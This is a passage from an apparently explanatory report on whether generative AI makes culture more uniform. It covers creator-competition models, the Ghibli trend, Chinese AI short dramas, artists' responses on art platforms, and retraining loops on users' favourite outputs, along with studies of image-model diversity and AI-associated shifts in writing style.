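The two are equal when p is 0.8, so in equilibrium each creator makes the more popular kind 80% of the time. Without competition, they would make it every time. But the best rate for the audience is 60%, since both kinds are then more likely to be available. Creators make the popular kind too often because part of what they earn from it comes from taking the other creator's audience, which gives that audience nothing new.

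With many creators, the outcome depends on how much crowding hurts. Suppose that each of C similar pictures earns

value / C^γ

The higher γ is, the faster earnings fall as copies accumulate. As the number of creators grows, the share who make each kind of picture becomes proportional to that kind's value raised to the power 1/γ. If the two kinds have values of 3 and 2, the popular kind makes up 69% of pictures when γ is 0.5, 60% when γ is 1 and 55% when γ is 2.

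Raghavan also had language models play Scattergories, a game in which players name something that fits a category and starts with a given letter. An answer scores only if nobody else gives it. The best model depended on how strong the competition was, so a model that does well alone may be a poor choice when many people use it. Switching models changed the answers much more than rewording the request did. By contrast, Nguyen and colleagues found that giving a model different personas increased variety more than mixing models did.

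The theory assumes that creators know what each kind of picture is worth. In practice, they know that a hit is popular but have to guess about anything new, which makes copying more attractive than the model implies. The theory also assumes that similarity always hurts, which Raghavan says isn't true of every market.

Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, models what happens if generators favour some kinds of work over others. Creators can make what they like themselves, at a cost, or take whatever a free generator gives them. Each item earns

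(demand / supply)^α

before the platform takes its cut, where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose people want pictures of a dog with a tennis ball. Half prefer terriers and half prefer greyhounds, but the generator draws terriers 80% of the time. If α is 0.5 and everyone uses the generator, a greyhound picture earns 1.58 and a terrier picture 0.79, for an average of 0.95. Drawing a greyhound by hand is worthwhile only if it costs less than the difference between 1.58 and 0.95, or about 0.63. If it costs more, greyhound fans go short, and the platform gets about 5% less engagement than it would if supply matched demand.

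Chaimanowong proposes a bonus for any item whose earnings pass a threshold. In the model, high earnings are a sign of short supply, so the bonus encourages people to make what generators neglect, and the platform doesn't need to detect AI. On a real platform, though, an item can also earn a lot because it copies a hit, and the bonus would then reward imitation. The model also leaves out people who steer the generator, which anyone can do by typing a specific prompt such as "greyhound".

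### The Ghibli trend

On 25 March 2025, OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT. Within a day or so, people were using it to turn family photos and memes into pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio behind *Spirited Away*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used one as his profile picture, and on 27 March he said demand was melting the company's graphics processors. A week later, the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said more than 130 million people had made over 700 million images of all kinds, including those in Ghibli style, since the launch.

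The craze passed quickly. By mid-April, many people had moved on to pictures of themselves as boxed action figures, made with the same tool.

Few of these people earned money from their pictures. They wanted their friends to enjoy the pictures, and friends did so partly because they had already seen similar ones. For a while, each new copy may have made the next one more rewarding, whereas in Raghavan's model each copy makes the next one less rewarding. Once everyone had seen dozens, another one was less fun. A reward that rises and then falls with the number of copies would produce this kind of boom and bust.

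The pictures shared a style, but most showed the poster's own family, pets or favourite meme. What people left to the tool became more alike than what they chose themselves, as with Kaggle code and Civitai prompts.

### Short dramas made in bulk

Short dramas are phone serials with very brief episodes. Chinese companies released about 367,000 of them in the first half of 2026, and 275,000 of these (75%) were AI dramas. *生成式AI入侵，被喂食“泔水”的人开始抵抗* (2026), an investigation that the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) republished, cites these figures from an industry association. The video app Douyin alone added about 1,226 AI dramas a day.

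A scriptwriter told the investigation's reporters that her studio required staff to use AI from March, and that her workload then rose from five or six scripts a month to more than ten. She said that a studio that keeps producing always has some chance of a hit. When one plot takes off, many near-identical dramas follow. In one popular plot, the hero returns to their home village to start a business, and the neighbours distrust and sabotage them. The scripts follow templates that fix when the villain appears and when the story turns.

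Most of these dramas fail. Only 0.47% of AI dramas passed 100 million plays, and fewer than 1.3% reached 50 million, which the article uses as the break-even point. If the rest earned nothing, each successful drama would have to earn about 77 times the average production cost for the industry to break even. But a studio that makes 100 dramas has roughly a 73% chance that at least one reaches 50 million plays.

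The share that makes money is probably higher than 1.3%. A worker at one company said that mass-produced dramas get only a fifth to two-fifths of her team's computing budget, so they should need fewer plays to cover their costs. Dramas released in June also had little time to attract viewers. Platforms gave AI dramas extra support early on, so imitation isn't the only reason for the boom. The evidence that plots are converging comes from a few people in the business, and the article has no measure of variety.

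The automated TikTok accounts that AI Forensics followed seem to rely on the same odds, but most people who use generators don't post in such volume. *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* found that the median AI creator on Pixiv had uploaded only two more works than the median human creator.

### Apps built for remixing

On 30 September 2025, OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* announced an app for making and sharing AI videos. Users could scroll through a feed of generated clips and remix each other's. Meta had launched Vibes, a similar feed with a remix feature, five days earlier.

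According to 腾讯科技's *上线只活了180天，AI应用层的泡沫被戳破了*, a report from Tencent's technology news service, Sora reached the top of Apple's App Store, but downloads kept falling and the computing costs were huge. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close the app, and it has been unavailable since 26 April. In October, 杨 (2026), in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, a brief on the Chinese site DoNews, passed on a report that OpenAI was in talks to hand Sora to a start-up that would turn it into a professional tool for film-makers, so the remix feed apparently isn't coming back.

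A remix that costs the user almost nothing can still be expensive for the company that runs the model. Studios making short dramas in China pay about 1 yuan per second of generated video, so a ten-second remix at that price would cost about $1.40, which is a lot for a clip that only a few friends may watch. Sora's closure is weak evidence that people had grown tired of remixing. Interest did fall, but OpenAI was also cutting projects that used a lot of computing power and moving resources to coding tools and business customers.

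### What happened to working artists

#### The NovelAI leak

On 6 October 2022, three days after NovelAI launched an anime image generator, hackers leaked its model and code online. Anyone with a suitable computer could then make anime pictures for almost nothing. In *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023) used the leak as a natural experiment on Mihuashi, a Chinese site where people commission artists. They compared orders for full-body anime characters, which the model could draw, with orders for wallpapers, which they expected it to struggle with.

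The paper reports that the average price fell by 64%, orders rose by 121% and revenue rose by 56%. These figures can't all be right, because 36% of the old price multiplied by 221% of the old orders gives only 80% of the old revenue. The researchers treated changes in logarithms as percentages. Converted correctly, their estimates are a 47% fall in price, a 235% rise in orders and a 76% rise in revenue.

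Most of the growth came from cheap orders for personal use. Artists who had registered before the leak won 97% of the orders after it, but the data end in February 2023, so newcomers had less than five months to get established. The comparison also covers only two categories of art, so anything else that increased demand for anime characters that winter would distort it.

The study suggests that cheaper production can increase artists' total earnings, at least at first. It doesn't show that artists earn more by copying. A customer who commissions a picture of their own character has little use for a copy of someone else's, whereas the same idea can succeed many times in a feed.

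#### DreamUp on DeviantArt

DeviantArt launched its own image generator, DreamUp, on 11 November 2022 and by default opted its users' art into the training data. It reversed the default two days later after protests. *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) compared 4,388 digital artists who didn't use AI with 559 makers of jewellery, dolls and other crafts, who were less exposed to image generators. After the launch, the digital artists posted 21% fewer works than the comparison predicted. A linear version of the analysis gave a 12% fall, which wasn't statistically significant.

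Lin looked at 1,467 DeviantArt artists who also had professional or business accounts on Instagram. In this group, digital artists posted 24% fewer works on DeviantArt but only 6% fewer on Instagram. Lin concludes that they were keeping work off DeviantArt rather than making less of it. That's probably right for many of them, but the Instagram result wasn't statistically significant, and its margin of error runs from an 18% fall to an 8% rise, so some may also have made less. Views per picture didn't clearly fall, so losing their audience to AI users doesn't seem to be why the artists left.

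Established artists who adopted AI posted about 55% more. A rough calculation from Lin's averages suggests that their share of works by established digital artists in the sample rose from about 31% to 47%. Human artists withdrew while AI users posted more, and both changes affected what others on the site could see and copy. But Midjourney and Stable Diffusion had come out only months earlier, so the increase among adopters may have little to do with DreamUp.

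#### Moving away from the crowd

In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied Pixiv artists who had joined before the launch of a major image generator and didn't adopt AI as their main tool. After the launch, illustrators uploaded less and viewers paid less attention to their work. Comic artists were less affected, which Kim and colleagues attribute to comics needing a consistent style from one picture to the next.

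Illustrators cut back their output more if they drew characters from franchises that attracted many AI-generated pictures. Those with greater exposure to AI also avoided the tags that AI users favoured and drew characters from a wider range of franchises. This is good field evidence that crowding pushes people to do something different, as in Raghavan's model. It doesn't show that Pixiv as a whole became more varied, because many illustrators could have branched out into the same few franchises.

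Lin describes a study by Christian Peukert and colleagues that suggests the opposite. After a stock image site released 25,000 pictures for AI research, the photographers who had taken them uploaded 40% fewer new ones. Their new pictures were also more like those already on the site, judging by the keywords. This may be because the photographers held back their more distinctive work, although Lin found no sign that DeviantArt's artists were withholding their best pictures.

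### Rules that change the incentives

Several art sites ban AI-generated images, including Fur Affinity, the print seller INPRNT and, with a few exceptions, the art section of Newgrounds. Others allow them but require a label. Pixiv lets users filter out labelled work and ranks it separately from hand-made work. In November 2025, TikTok announced a setting that lets users ask for less AI-generated content in their feeds.

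Labelling depends heavily on creators' honesty. Cubebrush, a marketplace for digital art, hides labelled AI work from its search results and shop pages, so anyone who admits to using AI loses nearly all their customers. DeviantArt requires a label and adds one automatically if a file's metadata shows that AI made it. When Lin checked about 8,000 artists who hadn't disclosed any use of AI, only four had received the automatic label. Either nearly all of them were honest, or undisclosed AI pictures rarely carry the metadata. According to Chaimanowong, compulsory disclosure is useful in one recent model while generators are immature, which suggests that labels may help less as the tools improve.

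Other platforms change what they pay for. YouTube allows AI videos but won't share advertising revenue with channels that post mass-produced or repetitive content. It renamed this rule its "inauthentic content" policy in July 2025. That month, Facebook said accounts that repeatedly reuse other people's videos, photos or text would temporarily lose access to its payment programmes and would reach fewer people. Facebook's rule might not stop someone who generates a new video with the same plot as a hit, since the files wouldn't match.

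If a platform only withholds payment for the copies it catches, it has to catch nearly all of them to make copying unprofitable. In the example at the start of this section, where a generated copy brings in $60 on average and costs $2, the platform would have to catch about 97%. Cutting off payments to a whole account is more effective, because one detected copy can then cost its owner the income from all the others.

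Shutterstock licenses images to AI developers and shares the revenue with contributors in proportion to how much they supply. Chaimanowong warns that without a reliable way to detect AI-generated images, such schemes may lead people to upload large numbers of them to get a bigger share.

The best evidence on how artists respond to platform policies comes from two Chinese art sites. Graffiti Kingdom banned AI-generated art on 22 February 2023. Two weeks later, its rival Lofter launched an image generator for profile pictures, then withdrew it within two days after a backlash. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* (Fu, 2026) reports that creators became less active on Lofter after the launch and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after the ban, at least in the short term. An earlier study of Lofter, which Lin cites, found that artists posted 40% to 50% fewer works and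 didn't return to their old level after Lofter removed the tool.

Lofter's generator was available so briefly that competition from its pictures can hardly explain a lasting fall in activity. Artists were probably reacting to what the launch suggested about the company's plans, even though Lofter said it hadn't trained the tool on their work. The results cover creators' activity but not the variety of their work. Comparing equal-sized samples of pictures from before and after Graffiti Kingdom's ban would show whether the extra activity added variety or only more pictures like the existing ones.

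## Training new models on popular outputs

In the loops described so far, people see popular work and imitate it. But if a company trains its next model on popular pictures made with the last one, even someone who has never visited a sharing gallery could get pictures that resemble the popular pictures there.

### How users' choices reach a model

People post the generated pictures they like and discard the rest, so when developers later collect images from the web in bulk, those choices shape the training data without anyone planning it. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* that LAION-5B, a very large collection of captioned web images, already contains generated ones. LAION also offers a subset, LAION-Aesthetics, for which a program picked good-looking images. That program was trained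 partly on people's ratings of AI-generated pictures. According to the documentation for the ratings, the raters weren't a diverse group.

Researchers have also deliberately collected users' favourites. Midjourney makes four pictures for each prompt, and users can ask for a larger version of the one they prefer. The JourneyDB dataset consists of these enlarged pictures, taken from Midjourney's Discord server. Midjourney users' pictures also help to train programs that predict which images people will prefer. One of these, *HPSv3* (2025), was trained on data that included 331,955 Midjourney images made from users' prompts. The *HPSv3* paper reports that an older program of this kind strongly favoured oil paintings. A new model could pick up the same bias if its developer used that older program to choose training images.

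Midjourney asks its users to help improve its models. Before releasing version 7, it showed people pairs of images made from random community prompts and asked which was more beautiful. *V8 Rating Party* describes one round of votes for learning what is bad and another for learning what is good. In *High-res rating*, Midjourney asks for votes to tune the look of versions 8.1 and 8.2. In an earlier post, it offered a free hour of computing time to each of the day's top 2,000 raters. It said the ratings would improve its algorithms, fill its explore page and help personalize the model. The same votes can influence both what the model makes and what people see on the explore page.

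Unlike likes, these votes don't depend on how many people saw a picture, because each rater compares two pictures side by side. But the prompts come from the community, so popular subjects will turn up more often. The votes may also carry less information than you'd expect from their number. The writer Gwern complained that the two pictures in nearly every pair barely differed in style.

None of these posts mentions training on the pictures that users enlarge, although people often assume that Midjourney does this. In a comment quoted by Willison (2023), the AI researcher Jim Fan made the reasonable guess that it did, since ignoring a signal so easy to collect would be a huge waste.

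Users can create a smaller feedback loop themselves. Someone on Civitai can generate a few hundred pictures in a new style, keep the best twenty and train a LoRA on them. Pictures that other people make with that LoRA could then become training data for the next one. This cycle might take days, while a new base model takes months or years. It isn't clear how many shared LoRAs are trained on generated pictures.

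### If only the favourites survive

Ferbach and colleagues study the extreme case, in which a company trains each new model only on pictures that users picked from the previous model's output. For each pick, the model makes K pictures and the user chooses one. Each picture i has a reward, r(i), which represents how much users like it, and

chance of choosing picture i = e^r(i) / Σ e^r(j)

where the sum covers all K pictures. The theory assumes that the next model reproduces the mix of chosen pictures exactly.

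Take a model that makes only two kinds of picture, A and B. Users see two pictures at a time, and when they see one of each, they pick A 60% of the time. If A's share of the output is p, both pictures show A with probability p², and there is one of each with probability 2p(1 − p). A's share of the picks, and so of the next model's output, is

next p = p² + 0.6 × 2p(1 − p) = p² + 1.2p(1 − p)

A's share rises from 50% to 55%, then 60%, then 65%. It reaches 89% after ten rounds, and after 22 rounds B makes up less than 1% of the output. This happens without users coming to dislike B, because each round applies the same mild preference to the mix left by the previous round.

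How fast A's share grows depends on how strong the preference is and how many pictures people choose from. With four pictures, A's share would rise to 57.5% in the first round instead of 55%. But if users picked A over B only 51% of the time, A would need about 110 rounds to reach 90%. When the preference is slight, A's share in the next few models would therefore still be far from its final level.

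Ferbach and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with any number of kinds, provided the rewards have an upper limit. Their main inequality is

next average ≥ current average + [(K − 1) / K] × variance / maximum

where the average, variance and maximum all refer to e^r. In the example, e^r can be 1.5 for A and 1 for B, because 1.5 / (1.5 + 1) is 60%. At the start the average is 1.25 and the variance is 0.0625, so the average must rise by at least 0.021. It actually rises by 0.025. As long as some pictures are more popular than others, the variance is above zero and the average keeps rising. It can't rise past the maximum, so the increases must shrink to nothing, and the variance must shrink with them.

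The variance in how much users like the pictures disappears, but some diversity can remain. If users liked cats and castles equally, and preferred both to everything else, both would survive in the same ratio as in the first model's output. Exact ties are probably rare, but a broad set of pictures that users like almost equally could last for many rounds.

The result also applies to companies that tune a model directly on people's ratings, a standard method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ferbach and colleagues show that when K is very large, repeatedly retraining on users' picks has the same effect as this method, and each extra round is equivalent to stronger tuning. A company that tunes a model strongly on ratings could therefore cause the same narrowing before any of the model's pictures return as training data.

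In their main experiments, Ferbach and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a classifier to simulate users. Each round, the model made 50,000 images and the simulated users kept 2,500. When the reward was the classifier's confidence that an image showed a plane, the model collapsed to planes within ten rounds, as one would expect if users only wanted planes.

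In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whatever class it recognised, so no class had a built-in advantage. The mix of classes still became steadily more uneven, presumably because the classifier recognised some more easily than others. This is closer to what might happen in a real gallery. Portraits could become more common even if people only reward polished pictures, because the generator's portraits may be more polished than its other pictures.

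### Mixing in reference data

Reference data is data from outside the loop, usually human-made, that a developer mixes into the training of a new model. If its share of the training set is m, then

next model = m × reference data + (1 − m) × users' picks

Suppose half of each training set in the example is reference data, split evenly between A and B. The rule becomes

next p = 0.25 + 0.6p − 0.1p²

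and A's share settles near 55%. The table shows where it settles for other amounts of reference data, and how often two random pictures from the model are then of different kinds.

| Reference data | A's final share | Two pictures differ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| 1% | 98% | 5% |
| 10% | 79% | 33% |
| 20% | 68% | 44% |
| 50% | 55% | 50% |

Any amount of reference data prevents B from disappearing, because every training set then contains fresh examples of it. Keeping the output close to an even split takes much more reference data. When Ferbach and colleagues made two-thirds of each training set real photographs in the CIFAR-10 experiment, the classes stayed roughly even. The average reward still rose for a while before levelling off, so users got more of what they liked while the other classes remained.

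*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) proves that the system settles at the same mix wherever it starts if the share of reference data is above 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of pictures users choose among. This threshold is one-half for two pictures and three-quarters for four. Exceeding it is sufficient but not always necessary, since the example has a single final mix even with 1% reference data.

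Clean reference data may become harder to find, given how many new web pages Pew's detector flagged. Developers can still use older collections, but those contain nothing about new styles or events.

### If tastes follow the model

In these calculations, users like the same things in every round. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let users' preferences drift towards what the model shows them. Each item has a list of numbers that describes its features, and a list of the same length, w, describes what users currently prefer. The reward is higher the more closely the two lists match. The model changes as before, through a mix of users' picks and any reference data, and then

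next w = (1 − β) × current w + β × average features of the new model's output

where β is the speed at which tastes adapt. Whether people's tastes really move like this is a separate question.

A simplified example shows how drifting tastes can change which output wins. Suppose users at first pick B over A 55% of the time, but A makes up 80% of the model's output. If tastes never changed, B would eventually take over. If instead the chance of picking A moves a tenth of the way towards A's share of the output each round, A's share first slips to 78%. But after two rounds users pick A slightly more than half the time, because the first model happened to make a lot of it, and A's share then rises towards 100%.

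Wei and colleagues show that without reference data, every item has an equilibrium in which the model produces only that item and users want only that item. For example, a model that drew only stormy lighthouses, for users who had come to want nothing else, would never change. The result does not show which equilibrium, if any, the system reaches.

The paper's proof that an item with an initial advantage eventually dominates covers only starting points already close to collapse, although its summary states the result more generally. Even if the items have no features in common, one must start with at least 87.5% of the output, and users' preferences must already be close to that item. The theorem doesn't cover a gallery in which fantasy portraits make up a fifth of the pictures and are slowly gaining share.

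The experiments start further from collapse, but they are a weak test of drifting tastes. Wei and colleagues also used CIFAR-10 with simulated users, and ran the loop for 20 rounds. When users initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95%. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. But β was only 0.01, so preferences moved 1% of the way each round, and users already preferred the category that eventually won. Fixed preferences would have led to the same winners. A better test would start with users who mildly prefer cats and a model that mostly makes airplanes.

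Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough reference data, the system has only one equilibrium and reaches it from any starting point. Their condition for how much data is enough is extremely strict because it has to cover the worst case. At the strength of preference used in the experiments, it would limit users' picks to about one ten-billionth of the training set.

In practice, much less reference data was enough. When it made up 90% of each training set, the classes stayed close to even for all 20 rounds, whether users initially preferred airplanes or cats. This wasn't a hard test, though, because airplanes would have made up only 19% of the training set even if users had picked only airplanes.

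Reference data also costs money, and rare material usually costs more. Wei and colleagues therefore looked for the cheapest mix of reference data that would keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each at 8% or more of the output. They set a much higher cost per image for these classes than for airplanes and cars. An even mix of all ten classes cost 41,000 units when it made up half of the training set, but it left all four classes below 8%. Raising its share to 80% met the target at a cost of 65,600 units. A mix aimed at the four rare classes met it for 44,043 units and made up only a third of the training set. The costs are invented, but the experiment suggests that a developer who knows which material is at risk can protect it with far less reference data.

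### Why the most unusual users matter

A retraining loop can reduce a culture's variety even if nobody likes, ranks or selects anything. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) presents a model in which variety falls because people settle for something close to what they wanted. Each user wants a result at some point on a scale, such as how far a news article leans to the left or right. They can accept the AI's default, work to explain what they want, or do the task alone for a fixed amount of effort.

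People with common tastes take the default because it is nearly right. Those with more unusual tastes explain themselves, and those with the most unusual tastes work alone. When someone does send the AI a message about what they want, the result is a weighted average:

output = k × message + (1 − k) × default

k = variance of the AI's training data / (that variance + noise in the message)

The noise is lower if the user puts more effort into the message. If the variance of the training data and the noise are both 1, the message's weight, k, is 0.5, and the result lands halfway between the request and the default. If later training data still follows a bell curve but has a variance of 0.25, the same message gets a weight of 0.2. Users then have to work harder to get the same result. Some give up, which makes the next training set even narrower.

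Whether this spiral ends in complete uniformity depends on how unusual the most unusual users are. The table gives the results when nobody works alone and the effort of explaining oneself stays the same.

| Range of preferences | Variety after repeated retraining |
|---|---|
| Nobody's taste lies beyond some limit | Disappears after a finite number of rounds |
| No limit, but the variance is finite | Never disappears in a finite number of rounds, but may shrink towards zero |
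| Extreme tastes are so common that the variance is infinite | The variance stays infinite |

If tastes vary only within a limit, there is a limit to how bad the AI's default output can be for anyone. As the AI's outputs narrow, writing a useful message takes more effort, until even people with the most unusual tastes accept the default. If tastes have no limit, the default is always bad enough for some people that they explain what they want, and their results keep some variety in the next training set. Castro and colleagues believe that this variety still shrinks to zero when preferences follow a bell curve, but they haven't proved it.

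Any real population has a most unusual member, so the first row of the table looks the most realistic. However, the theorem doesn't give the number of rounds the collapse would take, and real users can refuse to use AI. Castro and colleagues prove that this option always preserves some variety. In their simulations, variety falls until the most unusual users start working without AI. These users' work then makes the next training set more varied, the AI becomes useful to them again, they return to it, and the cycle repeats.

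Human-made work can widen a training set only if the developer gets to train on it. Work that artists kept off DeviantArt after it launched DreamUp, for example, couldn't widen a training set drawn from that site. Castro and colleagues note that leaving some human-made work out of training would speed up the spiral.

Another set of simulations included human-made data in each training set. When 1% of the training data came from the people with the most unusual preferences, the variance of users' results stayed at 0.57, compared with 1 for their actual preferences. When half of it came from the most typical people, the variance was only 0.05. The unusual examples by themselves would contribute a variance of only about 0.08, so most of the benefit seems to come from the AI becoming better at giving other unusual users what they ask for. Filters that remove odd or unpopular work could therefore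 make the AI worse at serving these users.

Making it easier for users to tell the AI what they want can also help. Castro and colleagues prove that if the effort this takes falls fast enough, all the lost variety can return. If it falls too slowly, the AI can collapse to a single default first, and after that its output no longer depends on what users tell it.

### How well the assumptions fit practice

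Most of this mathematics leaves out prompts. Midjourney makes four pictures for each prompt, so a user who asks for a butterfly picks a favourite from four butterflies. Retraining on those picks would mainly make butterflies look more alike. The range of subjects could also narrow, because popular prompts supply more of the training pictures, but people would still ask for whatever they wanted. The same pattern appears in Kaggle code and Ghibli-style family photos.

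Developers can also keep old data. Castro and colleagues cite work by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showing that models don't collapse if generated data is added to the original data instead of replacing it. That work concerns the errors that build up when a model trains on its own output, and keeping the original data does less to offset a steady preference for one kind of picture.

In the example with A and B, suppose a company keeps an original set with an even split and adds an equally large batch of users' picks every round. A then reaches 60% after ten rounds instead of 89%, and only about 70% after a hundred. Keeping the old data greatly slows the growth of A's share but doesn't stop it, because every new batch favours A. The old data helps much less if the batches grow. If each batch is as large as all the earlier data combined, A's share grows half as fast as it would with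 no old data.

Variety can disappear even when users have different tastes. Zhao and colleagues allow for disagreement by adding random variation to a reward that all users share, but without reference data, the system still ends up with only the pictures that have the highest average appeal. The example gives the same result for two groups with opposite tastes. If 60% of users always pick A and 40% always pick B, A wins 60% of the mixed pairs, as before, and B disappears.

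Pooling everyone's picks makes users' images more alike, so a company could avoid this by keeping each user's picks separate. Midjourney has taken some steps towards this. It runs a demographic survey that it says helps balance its default look across different types of people. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images*, the defaults had generally reflected the combined preferences and biases of Midjourney's community, while personalization learns from each user's own ratings and likes. For version 8, Midjourney strongly encouraged people to turn personalization on. Personalization could keep different users' images distinct, although each person might see a narrower range.

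People can also pick outputs carelessly or dishonestly. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) shows that a model still moves towards what users like if the bad picks tend to agree with users' real tastes, but may not if the bad picks tend to go against those tastes.

Many companies train models, and their training data includes output from each other's models. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyses two models that train on each other's output as well as their own. With enough real data, the pair settles at a single outcome. But training one model on more of its users' picks can make it suit those users less well, because the extra picks change the other model, whose output then returns to the first as training data. The study doesn't measure how varied the models' output is, so it doesn't show whether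 having several models protects variety.

Companies also filter training data deliberately. Castro and colleagues cite evidence that removing bad examples with a sufficiently accurate checker prevents the loss of performance that training on generated data can cause. This protects quality, but keeping only good pictures may also narrow the range of pictures.

*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) models a company that selects outputs to train on and a public that then selects which of the new model's outputs to share. If the two have any favourites in common, only those survive. If they have none, the company's favourites survive and the public can only choose among them. The paper assumes that the original data eventually becomes a negligible share of the training data and that everyone's preferences stay fixed, so this is another extreme case. A company that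 wanted variety could just as easily limit the number of fantasy portraits in its training set.

### Whether newer image models have become narrower

The best evidence across real generations of models comes from *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, in which Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open-source image models released between 2022 and 2025. With each model, they generated 100,000 images of 200 kinds of object, using just the object's name as the prompt. They then trained a classifier on each model's images and tested it on real photographs. The classifiers' accuracy tended to fall as the models got newer, even though newer models make more realistic pictures and follow prompts better.

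A smaller test, in which the trained program had to find objects in photographs, showed the same trend. The table gives the program's average precision scores, where higher is better.

| Source of training images | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 20.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | October 2022 | 11.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | February 2024 | 11.0 |
| Flux-dev | August 2024 | 6.5 |
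| Lumina 2 | January 2025 | 6.1 |
| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | 3.1 |

Images can be poor training material for reasons other than a lack of variety, such as the newer models' worse fine texture, so Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured variety more directly, using coverage and density. Coverage is the share of real images that have at least one generated image nearby in embedding space, and density is how thickly the generated images cluster around the real ones. Many of the models whose images were poor training material had high density and low coverage, meaning that they made many realistic images of a few typical scenes. A few, including SDXL, scored low on both, which suggests that their images had drifted away from real photographs altogether.

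Much of the lost variety came back when the prompts were detailed descriptions of real photographs, so the newer models can evidently still make varied pictures when given more instruction. Someone who types only "a dog" will probably get a more predictable dog than in 2022, but may not notice any loss if they describe the breed, the light and the muddy garden. This fits the findings of the master's thesis on Stable Diffusion mentioned earlier.

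Adamkiewicz and colleagues describe the newer models' range as "aesthetic-centric", which one would expect if developers had trained them on well-liked pictures. But the study doesn't test whether they did. The models come from different companies and differ in design, size and training data, so they aren't successive rounds of a single loop. Developers could have narrowed the output without using popular AI-generated pictures, by making models follow prompts more closely or by selecting attractive photographs. The study also leaves out closed models such as Midjourney, for which the use of votes is best documented.

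In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) had people judge how much images of the same thing varied in a particular respect, such as the colour of apples. They report that current models often produce very similar images, but they don't trace this to retraining. The outputs of the picture-and-caption loops described earlier became less varied without any retraining.

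*Breaking the Lock-in* (2026) gives a more mechanical explanation. When a model makes several images from one prompt, they tend to settle into similar layouts during the first few steps of removing noise. The paper's method changes what happens inside the model during generation to produce more varied images, with very little extra computation and no new training data. Like the results with detailed prompts, this suggests that some of the variety was still in the model but the usual way of generating images didn't bring it out.

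Midjourney could run a much better test than outside researchers can. It has models from before and after each round of voting, so it could give both the same prompts and measure how much each model's pictures vary. It could then train two versions of the next model, one with its own popular pictures and one without, to find out whether those pictures add to the effect.

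## Whether exposure changes taste and language

Even if no company retrained a model on popular posts, people who see a lot of generated work might start to write, draw or judge things differently. That is the fifth premise of the argument for homogenization, and it's easy to confuse with simpler explanations. Take the verb "delve", which early versions of ChatGPT used far more than most people do. If the word becomes more common, there are at least three possible reasons:

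- publishing: people post text that ChatGPT wrote
- adoption: people start using the word in their own writing and speech
- approval: people come to expect such words, or think better of writing that contains them

Publishing AI outputs is another effect of many people sharing a tool, and it would end if they stopped using the tool. They could still use the style and wording of those outputs in their own work, and approve of them in other people's. Only the approval would be a change of norm, because a norm exists only if people care whether others follow it.

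### AI-typical words in print

The Nature Asia press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Zhivar Sourati and colleagues. They analysed more than 880,000 texts, including news articles, academic papers, essays and political speeches, and concluded that language models are making writing styles more similar. They also had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite thousands of human texts, which reduced the variation in writing complexity by 21% to 50%. Software that guesses an author's personal characteristics was on average six percentage points less accurate on the rewritten versions.

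The meaning mostly survived, since 87% of the rewritten texts scored above 0.95 for similarity to the original. A score that high would be weak evidence if it came from the encoder that misled the Reddit study re-examined by Liu and Shu, but stronger evidence if it came from others. The rewriting test is evidence only about publishing, because it shows what happens to a text that goes through a model, and nobody checked whether the writers wrote differently afterwards.

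Scientific papers show a similar change. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compared papers from two periods and found that 13% of the words they shared had become significantly more or less common. Formal and specialised words became more common, and plainer ones less common. To separate style from topic, the researchers had a model paraphrase the older papers. Based on that comparison, they attribute the shift in style to AI. A likely cause is that scientists published text written with AI, but the same shift would appear if they had picked up the style by reading such text.

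Some of the recent change in writing would have happened without AI. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) covers 44 years of papers from CHI, a conference on how people use computers. On most measures, the writing had been changing slowly for decades before ChatGPT. Word choice was the exception, as average word length stayed within 0.2 characters of 5.2 from 1982 to 2020, then changed abruptly in the early 2020s. Someone who studied only the years around ChatGPT's release could easily mistake the slower, older changes for an effect of AI.

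#### News in 34 languages

Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, looked for the same pattern in news writing. For each language, Juzek took up to 100,000 news sentences from 2020 and 2021, cut them in half and had GPT-4.1-mini finish them. Each word then got a score:

score = log (share of the model's endings with the word / share of the human endings with the word)

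In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the human ones. In 24 of the 34 languages, verbs meaning "emphasize" were among the 200 words the model overused most.

Juzek then counted how often each language's 20 highest-scoring words appeared in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, they became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. On average, their frequency rose by 15.1%, while words that the model and people used at equal rates became 4.5% less common. The rise was 71% in German and 26% in English, but in Persian the words became a third less common.

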